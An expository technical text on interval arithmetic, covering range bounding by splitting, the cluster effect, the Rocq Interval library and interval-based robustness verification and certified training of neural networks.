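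Selective cutting often greatly reduces the number of evaluations. Suppose we use a centered form to compute the range of a function of n variables with an error of about ε. If we cut each side into N equal parts, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/N², so N must grow like 1/√ε. Madsen and Skelboe give the number of evaluations as (K₁/ε)^(n/2) for equal parts and K₂ · 2ⁿ · log₂(K₁/ε) for Skelboe's algorithm, where the constants K₁ and K₂ depend on the function. The second formula assumes finitely many separate peaks and troughs. With three variables, ε = 10⁻⁶ and both constants equal to 1, the formulas give a billion evaluations for equal parts and about 160 for Skelboe's algorithm.

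The factor 2ⁿ remains, however, and the constants can be large. Because computing ranges is NP-hard, no known method avoids exponential growth on every problem. Xu and colleagues report that solvers therefore usually bisect a box only as a last resort. Solvers first try to shrink the box by other means, because shrinking it in one direction often makes it possible to shrink it in others.

### The cluster effect

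Branch-and-bound programs often spend much of their time near the minimum, where they create many tiny boxes that they can't discard. This is called the cluster effect. It happens because the function is almost flat there, so its values on these boxes are only slightly above the minimum. Even a small excess width makes the lower end of an enclosure fall below the minimum.

For x(x − 1) on [0, 1], suppose the program already knows that f(1/2) = −1/4, and cuts the interval into equal pieces. It keeps every piece whose enclosure reaches −1/4 or lower:

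| Number of pieces | Kept with the natural extension | Kept with the mean value form |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 | 2 |
| 64 | 12 | 2 |
| 256 | 22 | 2 |
| 1,024 | 46 | 2 |

With the natural extension, the number of remaining pieces roughly doubles each time the pieces shrink to a quarter of their width, while the mean value form leaves only the two pieces that touch the minimum.

To see why the convergence order makes this difference, suppose we want the minimum of a function of n variables to within ε. Let λ be the smallest second derivative in any direction at the minimum point, and assume it is positive. At a distance d from that point, the function is at least about λd²/2 above its minimum, so the points where it is within ε of the minimum lie within about √(2ε/λ) of that point.

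With a method of order one, the lower end of an enclosure can be too low by up to Kw on a box of width w, where K is a constant. Keeping this error to at most ε may require boxes as narrow as ε/K. The region near the minimum is up to 2√(2ε/λ) wide in each direction, so the number of boxes along each side grows like ε^(−1/2), and the total in n dimensions grows like ε^(−n/2). Reducing ε by a factor of 100 multiplies the number of boxes by 100 for two variables and by a million for six.

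With a method of order two, the error is at most Kw², so boxes of width √(ε/K) are small enough. The region and the boxes now shrink at the same rate, so the number of boxes along each side is about √(8K/λ), which does not depend on ε.

Du and Kearfott, in *The Cluster Problem in Multivariate Global Optimization*, derived the same exponents, although their ε is the final width of the boxes. They also tested the prediction on a standard function of two variables with two global minima and 15 stationary points in the search region. These are the numbers of boxes left at the end:

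| Largest final box width allowed | Natural extension | Mean value form |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 105 | 35 |
| 0.05 | 149 | 23 |
| 0.025 | 291 | 29 |
| 0.0125 | 571 | 29 |
| 0.00625 | 1,140 | 27 |

The theory predicts that for two variables the first count doubles each time the width halves. After the first step the count does almost exactly double each time, while the count for the mean value form stays roughly constant.

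Order two does not make the number of boxes small in every case. The estimate √(8K/λ) applies to each direction, so with many variables the total can still be enormous. Neumaier wrote in 2002 that the number is exponential in the dimension for methods of order two. Wechsung, Schaber and Barton (2013), in *The cluster problem revisited*, show that this depends on the constant K. If K is at most λ/8, a single box covers the whole region near the minimum. Their formulas give the following numbers of boxes that are always enough:

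| Constant K | Boxes for n variables | Boxes for 10 variables |
|---|---|---|
| At most λ/8 | 1 | 1 |
| Above λ/8, at most λ/4 | 1 + 2n | 21 |
| Above λ/4, at most 3λ/8 | 1 + 2n² | 201 |

Once K exceeds 9λ/4, their estimate grows exponentially with n. Two methods of order two can therefore perform very differently. For example, using slopes instead of derivatives halves the excess width for x(1 − x) on [0.4, 0.5]. Such a difference in the constant could matter a great deal in ten dimensions.

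The estimates of Wechsung and colleagues assume that the minimum lies at the center of a box. If the minimum lies at a corner where boxes meet, up to 2ⁿ boxes contain it, and no enclosure can rule any of them out. A program can avoid this by placing a box around the minimum instead of relying on repeated halving.

The analysis also excludes minima where λ is zero, such as the minimum of x⁴ at 0. The function is even flatter there, and Du and Kearfott conclude that a method of at least order three is necessary. Their algorithm discards boxes only by comparing function values. Practical programs also use derivatives to discard boxes that cannot contain a minimum, and Du and Kearfott recommend adding an interval version of Newton's method.

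For the same reason, a bound takes more boxes to prove the closer it is to the true maximum. The gap between the two takes the place of ε. For x(1 − x), moving the bound from 0.26 to 0.2501 makes this gap 100 times smaller. With the natural extension, the number of boxes rises from 18 to 232, close to the tenfold growth expected in theory for one variable. With the mean value form, it rises only from 8 to 14, because the program needs just a few more rounds of cutting and each round leaves only two boxes to cut.

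### Splitting in the Rocq Interval library

The proof assistant Rocq, formerly Coq, is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Its Interval library combines splitting with derivatives and Taylor models. Version 4.11.4 appeared in February 2026, according to Rocq's *coq-interval* (2026). Other proof assistants have similar tools. *Verified Real Number Calculations* describes a library for PVS that combines splitting with Taylor series, and LeanCert's *Automated Interval Arithmetic Tactics* lists commands for Lean that prove bounds by subdivision or global optimization.

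The Rocq library's main command, `interval`, tries to prove a bound that the user has stated. A related command, `interval_intro`, computes an enclosure that the user can then apply elsewhere in a proof. The library's main author, Melquiond, in *CoqInterval*, describes three options for handling a variable x:

| Option | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| `i_bisect x` | Cuts the interval for x until the bound holds on every piece | Roughly proportional to the final number of pieces |
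| `i_autodiff x` | Computes the derivative with respect to x and uses its sign | About twice as slow on each piece |
| `i_taylor x` | Computes a Taylor model in x, of degree 10 by default | Much slower than `i_autodiff` |

If the user lists several variables for bisection, the program cuts them in turn. The default depth limit is 15 for `interval`, which allows up to 2¹⁵ = 32,768 pieces, and 5 for `interval_intro`, which allows up to 32. At depth 15, plain bisection of x(1 − x) on [0, 1] can prove an upper bound of 0.25002 but not 0.25001.

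Since `i_autodiff` doubles the time for each piece, it saves time only if it cuts the number of pieces by more than half. It can do so only when x occurs more than once. Taylor models can reduce the number of pieces further, but they sometimes fail on a bound that `i_autodiff` can prove. The two do not work together, so the user has to choose one.

One of the library's examples proves that x < 1 + x³ for every x ≥ −1. The proof script first rewrites the inequality as x − (1 + x³) < 0, which puts both occurrences of x in one expression. It then calls `interval` with `i_bisect x` and `i_autodiff x`.

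Bisection alone cannot prove this claim, because x has no upper limit. However often we cut, one piece has the form [c, ∞). On that piece, the enclosures of x and 1 + x³ both extend to infinity, so subtracting one from the other gives the whole number line.

We can solve this problem with the derivative, 1 − 3x². It is at most −2 on [1, ∞), so the expression decreases there. Its largest value on that piece is at x = 1, where it equals 1 − 2 = −1.

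That leaves [−1, 1]. On a piece [p, q], the natural extension of x − (1 + x³) has the upper end q − 1 − p³. This is 1 for the whole interval and 0 for each half, which is not enough because the claim requires a number below 0. Four equal pieces give −0.5, −0.875, −0.5 and −0.125. Together with [1, ∞), these five pieces prove the claim for every x ≥ −1. (The program may choose different cuts.)

*Formal Proofs and Numerical Computations* (Melquiond, 2022) gives an example that needs Taylor models. Computers often calculate the exponential function with an approximate formula. The task is to prove that one such formula, computed without rounding, has a relative error of at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ for t between −0.35 and 0.35.

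The error is the difference between two nearly equal functions of t, divided by exp(t). Plain interval arithmetic treats the two functions as independent, so on a piece of width w it gives error bounds of at best about ±w. Proving the claim this way would take more than 10¹⁷ pieces. The derivative of the error does not help much either, because its terms also nearly cancel.

With `i_taylor`, the program computes a Taylor model of the relative error on each piece and checks whether the enclosure lies within the required bounds. If it doesn't, the program cuts the piece and repeats the process on the smaller pieces. Most of the cancellation now takes place between the polynomials' coefficients. With `i_bisect`, `i_taylor` and 80-bit precision, the proof took 2.768 seconds.

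## Where networks repeat variables, and what plain intervals lose

A neural network computes its output from a formula, so interval arithmetic can bound the output just as it bounds x(1 − x). But even a small network uses each input many times, and the excess width usually grows from layer to layer.

### Networks and robustness

A feed-forward network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x and computes the affine map Wx + b, where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. Each output is therefore a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Most layers then apply an activation function to each output, commonly ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with 0. A neuron is the unit that computes one of the resulting numbers. In an image classifier, the inputs are pixel values, the last layer gives one score per class, and the network predicts the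 class with the highest score.

Changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier predict the wrong class. A network is robust on an image if its prediction stays correct whenever each pixel changes by at most ε. The pixels can change independently, so the allowed images form a box. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) defines robustness as requiring the score of the correct class minus the score of each other class to be positive everywhere on the box. With ten classes, this means proving nine lower bounds. Deciding whether they hold is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

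### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation, or IBP, is interval arithmetic carried out layer by layer. It is convenient to describe each box by its center c and its radius r, which lists half the width of each interval. An affine layer turns this box into one with

center Wc + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is W with every weight replaced by its absolute value. To see why, take one output, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. Changing xⱼ by up to rⱼ changes the output by up to |wⱼ|rⱼ. The inputs are independent, so all these changes can push the output in the same direction at once. ReLU never decreases, so IBP applies it to the two endpoints of each interval.

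Interval arithmetic gives the exact range of each output of an affine layer taken alone, because each input occurs once in the weighted sum. The bounds first become loose when a later layer combines outputs that share inputs.

LeanCert's *Neural Network Verification Example* has a network small enough to check by hand. Its first layer computes x − y and x + y, and its second layer adds the two results after ReLU. The inputs x and y both lie in [0.4, 0.6].

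| Step | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Affine layer | x − y in [−0.2, 0.2] | x + y in [0.8, 1.2] |
| ReLU | [0, 0.2] | [0.8, 1.2] |

Adding the last two intervals gives [0.8, 1.4]. The network computes 2x when x ≥ y and x + y otherwise, so its range is [0.8, 1.2]. An output of 1.4 would require x − y = 0.2 and x + y = 1.2, which means x = 0.7, a value outside the allowed inputs. Both intervals in the first layer are exact, but the box they form contains pairs of values that no allowed input produces.

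The same loss can occur when a program compares two scores. Suppose the last layer computes the scores h + 1 and h from a neuron h in [0, 10]. Bounding each score separately and then subtracting gives [1, 11] − [0, 10] = [−9, 11], although the first score is always higher by 1. The program can avoid this by subtracting the weights before it computes any intervals. The difference is then 0 · h + 1 = 1.

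### Two neurons that compute the same thing

Subtracting the weights does not help when the variable is repeated in an earlier layer. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x) for x in [0, 1], and the last layer subtracts one from the other. The network always outputs 0, but IBP gives each neuron the interval [0, 1] and the output [−1, 1], just as interval arithmetic does for x − x.

Trained networks rarely contain two identical neurons, but their neurons do share inputs. If every neuron in a layer uses every output of the layer before it, a network with two hidden layers of 500 neurons has 500 × 500 = 250,000 paths from each pixel to each score. Written out as a formula, the score contains that pixel 250,000 times. (A hidden layer is any layer between the inputs and the final outputs.)

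As with expressions, the enclosure depends on how the network computes its function. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) shows two ReLU networks for the same function, which equals 1 − x on [0, 1]. On that interval, IBP gives [0, 3/2] for one network and the exact range, [0, 1], for the other.

The choice of input box can also lose dependence before the first layer. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that reconstructs images from radio signals. An error in the receiver rotates all the signal's symbols by the same unknown angle. A box around the received signal lets every coordinate vary separately, as if each symbol had its own angle. Le and colleagues instead add the rotation to the network as an extra first layer, with the two coordinates of the rotation as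 its inputs. For their large network, this lowered the median bound on the reconstruction error from 0.46 to 0.27.

### How the loss grows with depth

The wrapping effect also occurs in networks. The 45-degree rotation from the earlier example is an affine layer that maps x and y to (x − y)/√2 and (x + y)/√2. Eight such layers in a row return the original x and y, but IBP gives a box 16 times as wide as the input box.

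Adding ReLU does not necessarily change this. If each layer first adds a constant large enough to make all its values positive, ReLU outputs them unchanged, and the next layer can subtract the constant. A ReLU is stable if its input keeps one sign throughout the box, and unstable if its input can take both signs. Throughout the box, a stable ReLU either passes its input on or outputs 0.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, give a formula for the loss in networks without activation functions. For affine layers with weights W₁, …, W_L and an input box of radius r, the radii are

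exact: |W_L ⋯ W₁| r

IBP: |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| r.

The exact calculation multiplies the weight matrices before taking absolute values, so positive and negative contributions can cancel, but IBP prevents this by taking the absolute values of each matrix first. The eight rotations multiply to the identity matrix, so the exact radius is r. Under IBP, each |W| multiplies the radius by √2, so after eight layers it is 16r.

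The formula also shows when IBP is exact across two layers. An input can reach an output through several hidden neurons, and each path contributes the product of its two weights. IBP is exact on every box only if, for each input and output, no two of these products have opposite signs. This is the earlier rule for harmless repeats, applied to paths.

The condition is severe. If no weight is 0, any two hidden neurons must have either the same signs on all their weights or opposite signs on all of them. A network with d inputs and d outputs has d² combined effects, one for each pair of input and output, but we can choose the signs of only 2d − 1 of them. With ten inputs and ten outputs, we can choose 19 of 100. Even the two outputs x + y and x − y can't meet the condition, because three of their four effects are positive, which would force the effect of y on x − y to be positive too.

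Mao and colleagues measure the loss of precision by tightness, the exact width divided by the width from IBP. A tightness of 1 means IBP is exact, and 0.01 means its box is 100 times too wide. Before training, a network's weights are usually random. With d hidden neurons, each input affects each output through d products of weights with random signs. The size of their sum grows roughly in proportion to √d, while the sum of their absolute values grows in proportion to d, so the tightness falls roughly in proportion to 1/√d. For 500 hidden neurons, it is about 0.056.

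Tightness falls exponentially as layers are added. Mao and colleagues' bound implies a tightness below 0.0002 for six random layers with at least 500 neurons in every hidden layer. They again leave out activation functions in these calculations, but ReLU networks followed the same pattern in their experiments.

Plain interval arithmetic can also give extremely wide bounds for trained networks. In *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, Szász and Bánhelyi (2024) tested a network with four layers of 1,024 neurons on input intervals of width 0.02. The output intervals had an average width of 1,088.51 with plain interval arithmetic and 1.20 with a method that kept linear expressions for the neurons. Both methods' intervals contain the true range, so at least 99.8% of the plain interval width was excess.

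### Repeated variables in a transformer

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, processes a list of vectors, each representing a token such as a word or part of an image. Most of the operations that distinguish a transformer from a plain feed-forward network use the same quantity more than once.

A residual connection adds a block's input x to its result g(x), giving x + g(x). If g(x) = −x/2 and x lies in [0, 1], the output is x/2, with range [0, 1/2]. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] + [−1/2, 0] = [−1/2, 1], which is three times as wide. After ten such blocks in sequence, the true width is about 0.001 and the computed width is about 58.

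Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. With two scores, the first weight is

exp(x₁) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂)).

If both scores lie in [0, 1], the numerator lies in [1, e] and the denominator in [2, 2e]. Dividing these intervals gives about [0.18, 1.36], but the weight cannot exceed 1. Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(x₁) gives 1/(1 + exp(x₂ − x₁)), in which each score occurs once. Interval arithmetic on this form gives the exact range, about [0.27, 0.73].

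The same rewriting works for n scores, where the denominator is 1 + exp(x₂ − x₁) + … + exp(xₙ − x₁). x₁ occurs n − 1 times, but raising any one occurrence raises the weight, so the repeats don't widen the bounds.

Attention uses such weights to average information from different tokens. Each score is a sum of products between a query computed from one token and a key computed from another. When a token is compared with itself, the query and key both depend on the same vector. If both are the single number x, the score is x · x, and its interval enclosure can include negative values, which are impossible for a square.

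The averaging step then loses the fact that the weights add up to 1. Suppose two tokens both have the value 10, so any average of them is 10. With both weights in [0.27, 0.73], interval arithmetic gives about [5.4, 14.6]. If v₁ and v₂ are the values and p is the first weight, we can rewrite the average as v₂ + p(v₁ − v₂), which gives exactly 10 here. But if the values can vary too, this form may not be exact, because it repeats v₂ with opposite signs.

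Plain intervals can lose even more on layer normalization. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides the result by their standard deviation, so every entry affects both the numerator and the denominator. To avoid division by zero, programs add a small constant, often 10⁻⁵, to the variance before taking the square root.

For a vector with x₁ in [2, 3] and x₂ in [0, 1], the first normalized entry is always between 0.9999 and 1. Interval arithmetic puts the mean in [1, 2] and x₁ minus the mean in [0, 2]. The computed variance can be as low as 0, so the smallest divisor is about 0.0032 and the final enclosure is about [0, 632]. Writing x₁ minus the mean as (x₁ − x₂)/2, and treating the other entry the same way, narrows the enclosure to about [1/3, 3].

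A transformer repeats these operations over many blocks. In *InTAct*, Krukowski, Helm and colleagues (2025) use intervals to preserve an image classifier's earlier behavior while it learns new tasks. They apply the interval calculation only to affine layers in the final classifier. They write that carrying it through the whole transformer would make the bounds far too wide because of the wrapping effect.

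### A limit for three points

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that, for one demanding kind of robustness, no ReLU network, whatever its weights, avoids the loss of precision from interval arithmetic.

Their example has three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2. The network's output must be positive at 0 and negative at −2 and 2. Neighboring points are 2 apart, so intervals of radius less than 1 around them do not overlap. The network is completely provable if IBP proves the correct sign on the interval around each point for every radius below 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that no feed-forward ReLU network achieves this, whatever its size or shape.

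The function 1 − |x| has the correct signs, and a network can compute it as

1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

On [−r, r], both ReLUs have the interval [0, r], so IBP gives [1 − 2r, 1], which proves that the output is positive only when r is below 1/2. The output is actually positive on the whole interval whenever r is below 1. The IBP bound is looser because it allows ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) to be large together, although at least one of them is always 0.

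The general proof starts from the boundary points −1 and 1. A completely provable network must be positive everywhere between them and negative just outside them. Its output is continuous, so it must be 0 at both points. Mirman and colleagues then show that whenever a network gives the same output at two points, the IBP bounds for some interval strictly between them include that output.

In the example, the two ReLUs have the values (0, 1) at x = −1 and (1, 0) at x = 1. Both pairs add up to 1, and so does their midpoint, (1/2, 1/2). IBP includes this midpoint once the input interval grows to [−1/2, 1/2], so its enclosure contains the output 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 well before the interval reaches −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues extend this argument to every ReLU network by induction on its operations.

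The proof depends on which operations are available. If the absolute value is a single operation, 1 − |x| uses x once, and IBP gives its exact range. Mirman and colleagues note that their theorems do not apply to such activation functions, although in preliminary experiments these functions made neither training nor proving easier.

### A stronger limit for one hidden layer

A ReLU network with only one hidden layer cannot fit some datasets in a way that IBP can verify, even when the intervals are well apart. Mirman and colleagues place points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with labels that alternate between −1 and 1. The network must output each label exactly at its point, and IBP must prove the correct sign within a distance α of each point. For any α between 0 and 1, they prove that no ReLU network with one hidden layer can do this for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, where ⌈2/α⌉ is 2/α rounded up. This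 rules out 9 or more points for α = 0.5, and 25 or more for α = 0.1.

Each hidden neuron contributes a term m · ReLU(nx + b), which bends the graph once and changes its slope by |mn|. The graph has to turn repeatedly to follow the alternating labels, so the network needs many such neurons. Once a neuron becomes active as x moves in one direction, it stays active as x continues in that direction, so active neurons accumulate towards at least one end of the row of points.

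The function can remain moderate there because positive and negative slopes cancel, but IBP adds their absolute values. With enough points, the enclosure around the first or last point becomes wide enough to contain both positive and negative numbers, and the proof fails.

This limits what IBP can prove, not what the network can compute. Mirman and colleagues also show that one hidden layer is enough to give the correct sign around every point in any finite labeled set on a line, within any radius less than half the smallest distance between points.

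### Why tight networks still exist

A second hidden layer can stop the accumulation by cutting off large values. For the points −2, 0 and 2, let

u(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(5(x − 0.9))).

This function is 0 up to x = 0.9, rises to 1 at x = 1.1 and stays there. For the network 1 − 2u(x) − 2u(−x), IBP gives exactly 1 on [−0.9, 0.9]. On [1.1, 2.9], the inner ReLU of u(x) lies in [1, 10], and the outer ReLU gives the same result for every value in that range, so IBP gives exactly −1. By symmetry, it also gives −1 on [−2.9, −1.1]. IBP therefore proves that this network has the correct sign within radius 0.9 of all three points.

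A similar network with a steeper rise between 0.99 and 1.01 works for radius 0.99. Every radius below 1 has such a network, but no single network works for all of them.

Baader and colleagues prove a much more general result. For any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and any error δ > 0, some ReLU network has IBP bounds within δ of the endpoints of f's exact range on each box in the region. They cut the function into thin horizontal slices and build a network for each slice. A cut-off like the one in u keeps each slice's enclosure within the slice's height. Only the few slices near the top and bottom of the range can then cause an error, so the errors do not add up over all the slices.

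The two theorems are compatible because the second allows an error. Near the boundary points −1 and 1, a continuous function with the required signs must come close to 0. For a fixed radius below 1, its values stay some distance from 0, and we can choose δ smaller than that distance. As the radius approaches 1, the distance shrinks to 0, so any fixed δ is eventually too large.

Mirman and colleagues use their theorems to explain the low accuracy of provably robust networks. The three-point theorem gives little support for this explanation, because practical tests use one fixed radius, usually much smaller than half the distance between images of different classes. The result for one hidden layer applies at a fixed radius, but practical image classifiers have more layers.

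The approximation theorem doesn't help much in practice either. It implies that for any accurate and robust network, there is another that is about as accurate and for which IBP can prove nearly the same bounds. But the construction covers the input space with a grid. A small color image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so even splitting each input's range in two gives 2³⁰⁷² cells. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, 2020) extends the theorem to other activation functions and proves that no efficient general construction exists.

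*Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves a version for the rounded numbers that computers use. In that setting, there is a network whose interval bounds exactly match the range of the rounded target function. The three-point argument does not apply there because it needs radii arbitrarily close to 1, and a computer can represent only finitely many radii.

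### Training a network for tight bounds

In practice, people look for networks with tight bounds by training them. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's scores are on example images. IBP training instead computes the loss from the worst ends of the score intervals, which are the lower end for the correct class and the upper ends for the others. Reducing this loss pushes the weights towards values for which IBP can prove robustness. Such methods are called certified training.

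For each image, adversarial training searches for an allowed change that makes the loss large, then trains the network on the changed image. The trained network often resists attacks well, but verifiers can rarely prove that it does.

IBP usually works better for certified training than methods with tighter bounds. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite earlier work that attributes this to the loss changing less smoothly with the weights when the bounds are tighter, which makes it harder to minimize.

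Mao and colleagues measured how IBP training affects a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of color photographs in ten classes. The allowed change was 2/255, two of the 255 steps in a pixel's brightness. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the prediction is correct and robust. SABR is a certified training method that applies IBP only to a small box around an image found by an attack.

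| Training method | Accuracy | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 81.2% | 0.001 | Not reported |
| SABR | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% |
| IBP | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |

IBP training made the bounds about 800 times tighter than adversarial training did, but accuracy was 18 percentage points lower. The sign condition helps explain the lower accuracy, since tight bounds restrict which functions the weights can represent. In the table, SABR's network has looser bounds than IBP's but is more accurate, and the verifier proved robustness for more images, so the tightest bounds are not necessarily the most useful.

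Most recent methods therefore mix IBP with adversarial training. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains a network both to imitate an adversarially trained network and to reduce the IBP loss. The table compares AD-CERT with plain IBP training and the adversarially trained networks it imitates. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and TinyImageNet contains photographs in 200 classes.

| Images | Allowed change | Adversarial: accuracy | IBP: accuracy / certified | AD-CERT: accuracy / certified |
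|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.47% | 98.87% / 98.26% | 99.25% / 98.53% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.43% | 98.54% / 93.80% | 98.85% / 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.67% | 67.49% / 55.99% | 79.21% / 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.55% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 53.69% / 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 46.78% | 26.77% / 19.82% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

On the digits, certified training lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10 with the larger change, AD-CERT is almost 20 points less accurate than the adversarially trained network, and its certified accuracy is barely higher than that of plain IBP training. The loss in accuracy is even larger relative to networks trained without regard to robustness, which reach over 99% on CIFAR-10 according to Hwang and colleagues.

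Melis and colleagues list the certified accuracy of the adversarially trained networks as approximately zero because their verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are a small sample, but De Palma tested a similar CIFAR-10 network on 500 images and certified only 1.2% of them at 2/255. A strong set of attacks failed on about 73% of the test images, so many of the uncertified predictions may still be robust.

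De Palma also trained networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. An adversarially trained network reached 40.30% accuracy, and the certified network that learned from it reached 28.17%. Over six training runs, the average certified accuracy was 14.12%. All these certified figures come from verifiers that add linear bounds and splitting, so plain IBP would prove robustness for no more images than these verifiers do.

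Progress on large input changes has been slow. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned several methods systematically and compared them over a range of trade-offs between accuracy and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, plain IBP was still among the best methods when accuracy mattered more. At 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, newer methods were clearly better, and better tuning improved their results beyond those published.

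Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly choose training settings based on results on the test images, which makes the published figures too optimistic. When the team chose the settings on separate CIFAR-10 images, the test results were worse for every method.

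## Tighter bounds for networks: linear forms, derivatives and splitting

Certified training adapts a network to loose bounds, while other methods compute tighter bounds without changing the network. Interval bound propagation stores only two numbers for each neuron, so it does not record which inputs two neurons share. Linear bound propagation bounds each neuron above and below by linear functions of the inputs, so shared inputs can cancel, much as they do in affine arithmetic. Two well-known versions are CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019).

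### Two lines around each ReLU

Affine layers and stable ReLUs are already linear, so only unstable ReLUs need an approximation. Suppose the number z that enters one lies in [l, u], with l negative and u positive. The graph bends at 0, so no single line matches it. Le and colleagues describe the usual pair of lines around the graph:

upper line: u(z − l)/(u − l)

lower line: αz, for any α from 0 to 1.

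The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the bend and never rises above the graph. For z in [−1, 1], the upper line is 0.5z + 0.5.

To find an upper bound on some later quantity, such as a score, the program works backwards:

1. Write the quantity as a weighted sum of ReLU outputs plus a constant.
2. Replace each ReLU output by its upper line if its weight is positive, and by its lower line if its weight is negative. This can only raise the sum.
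3. Replace each z by its formula in terms of the previous layer, and repeat from step 1 until only the network's inputs remain.
4. Add up the coefficients of each input. Terms with opposite signs cancel here.
5. Evaluate the resulting linear formula once on the input box.

For a lower bound, the program swaps the two lines in step 2. After step 4 each input occurs only once, so step 5 finds the formula's exact range, and all the excess width comes from the lines around unstable neurons. A chain of affine layers has no such neurons, and *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) notes that linear bound propagation adds no error there. This method gives the exact box for the eight rotations that made the interval box 16 times too wide.

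The lines depend on l and u, so the program has to bound the input of every ReLU before it can bound anything later. Interval bound propagation can compute l and u with little computation, but the resulting bounds can be very loose. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, used it for some neurons when they divided a calculation between two graphics processors (GPUs). On the deepest of three digit classifiers, this moved the final lower bounds by up to 792 and the upper bounds by up to 750. The bounds were still correct, but far too wide to prove anything useful.

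### A small example

Suppose again that two neurons both compute ReLU(x) and the last layer subtracts one from the other, but now let x range over [−1, 1]. The output is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1].

With α = 0.5, the upper bound is the first neuron's upper line minus the second neuron's lower line, (0.5x + 0.5) − 0.5x = 0.5. The lower bound is the first neuron's lower line minus the second neuron's upper line, 0.5x − (0.5x + 0.5) = −0.5. Linear bounds therefore give [−0.5, 0.5], which is half as wide as the interval result.

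The terms in x have cancelled, but the constant remains. At x = 0, the two lines allow a neuron any value from 0 to 0.5, and the calculation still lets one neuron be 0.5 while the other is 0. So the dependency problem remains, but only in the gap between the lines.

For a general α, the upper end is 0.5 + |0.5 − α|, which is 1 for both α = 0 and α = 1. DeepPoly always sets α to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines, so its bound here is no tighter than the one from plain intervals. A later method, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient descent to tighten the final bound. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a correct bound, so the program can stop adjusting at any time.

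No slope is best for every purpose. For a lower bound on a single neuron ReLU(x) over [−1, 1], α = 0 gives the exact answer, 0, whereas α = 0.5 gives −0.5, which is worse than interval arithmetic. α-CROWN therefore uses separate slopes for different bounds, which takes a lot of memory.

Cutting the input at 0 removes the remaining error. Both neurons output 0 on [−1, 0] and x on [0, 1], where the linear formula x − x cancels to 0. With the same cut, plain intervals also give 0 on the left half, but on the right half they still give [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1].

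The cut works so well because each half lies in one linear region, a set of inputs on which no ReLU's input changes sign. Boetius and colleagues use this in a program that computes exact measures of how much each input contributed to a network's output. The program keeps dividing the problem into smaller pieces, and the bounds for a piece are exact once the network is linear on it.

### ReluVal

ReluVal, an early verifier, combined linear formulas with derivatives and bisection. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) identifies the dependency problem as the main difficulty in applying interval arithmetic to networks.

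Their example has inputs x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5]. Two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. The goal is to prove that the output never exceeds 20. Interval arithmetic gives [11, 27] − [5, 11] = [0, 22], which is too wide. Both neurons are always positive, so the output is x + 2y, with range [6, 16]. Bisection also works, since splitting the interval for y at 3 and using plain intervals on each half gives [2, 20] overall, which is just enough to prove the bound.

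ReluVal stores a lower and an upper linear formula for each neuron, a pair that Wang and colleagues call a symbolic interval. At an unstable ReLU, it loses more precision than CROWN does. It replaces the lower formula with 0 and, if the upper formula can be negative, replaces the upper formula with its largest value. For our two copies of ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], this gives [−1, 1] again. ReluVal relies on bisection to make such neurons stable.

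It computes smear values from enclosures of the derivatives to choose which input to split. It also applies the monotonicity test and evaluates the network at sample points to look for a counterexample.

Wang and colleagues tested ReluVal on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system consists of 45 small networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The five outputs are scores for possible instructions, such as a weak left turn, and the system chooses the instruction with the lowest score. Property 1 requires that when the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500.

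The comparison was with Reluplex, a verifier from 2017 that uses a logical solver. These are the total times for some of the properties:

| Property | Networks | Reluplex | ReluVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | Over 443,560 s, unfinished | 14,603 s |
| 2 | 34 | 123,420 s | 117,243 s |
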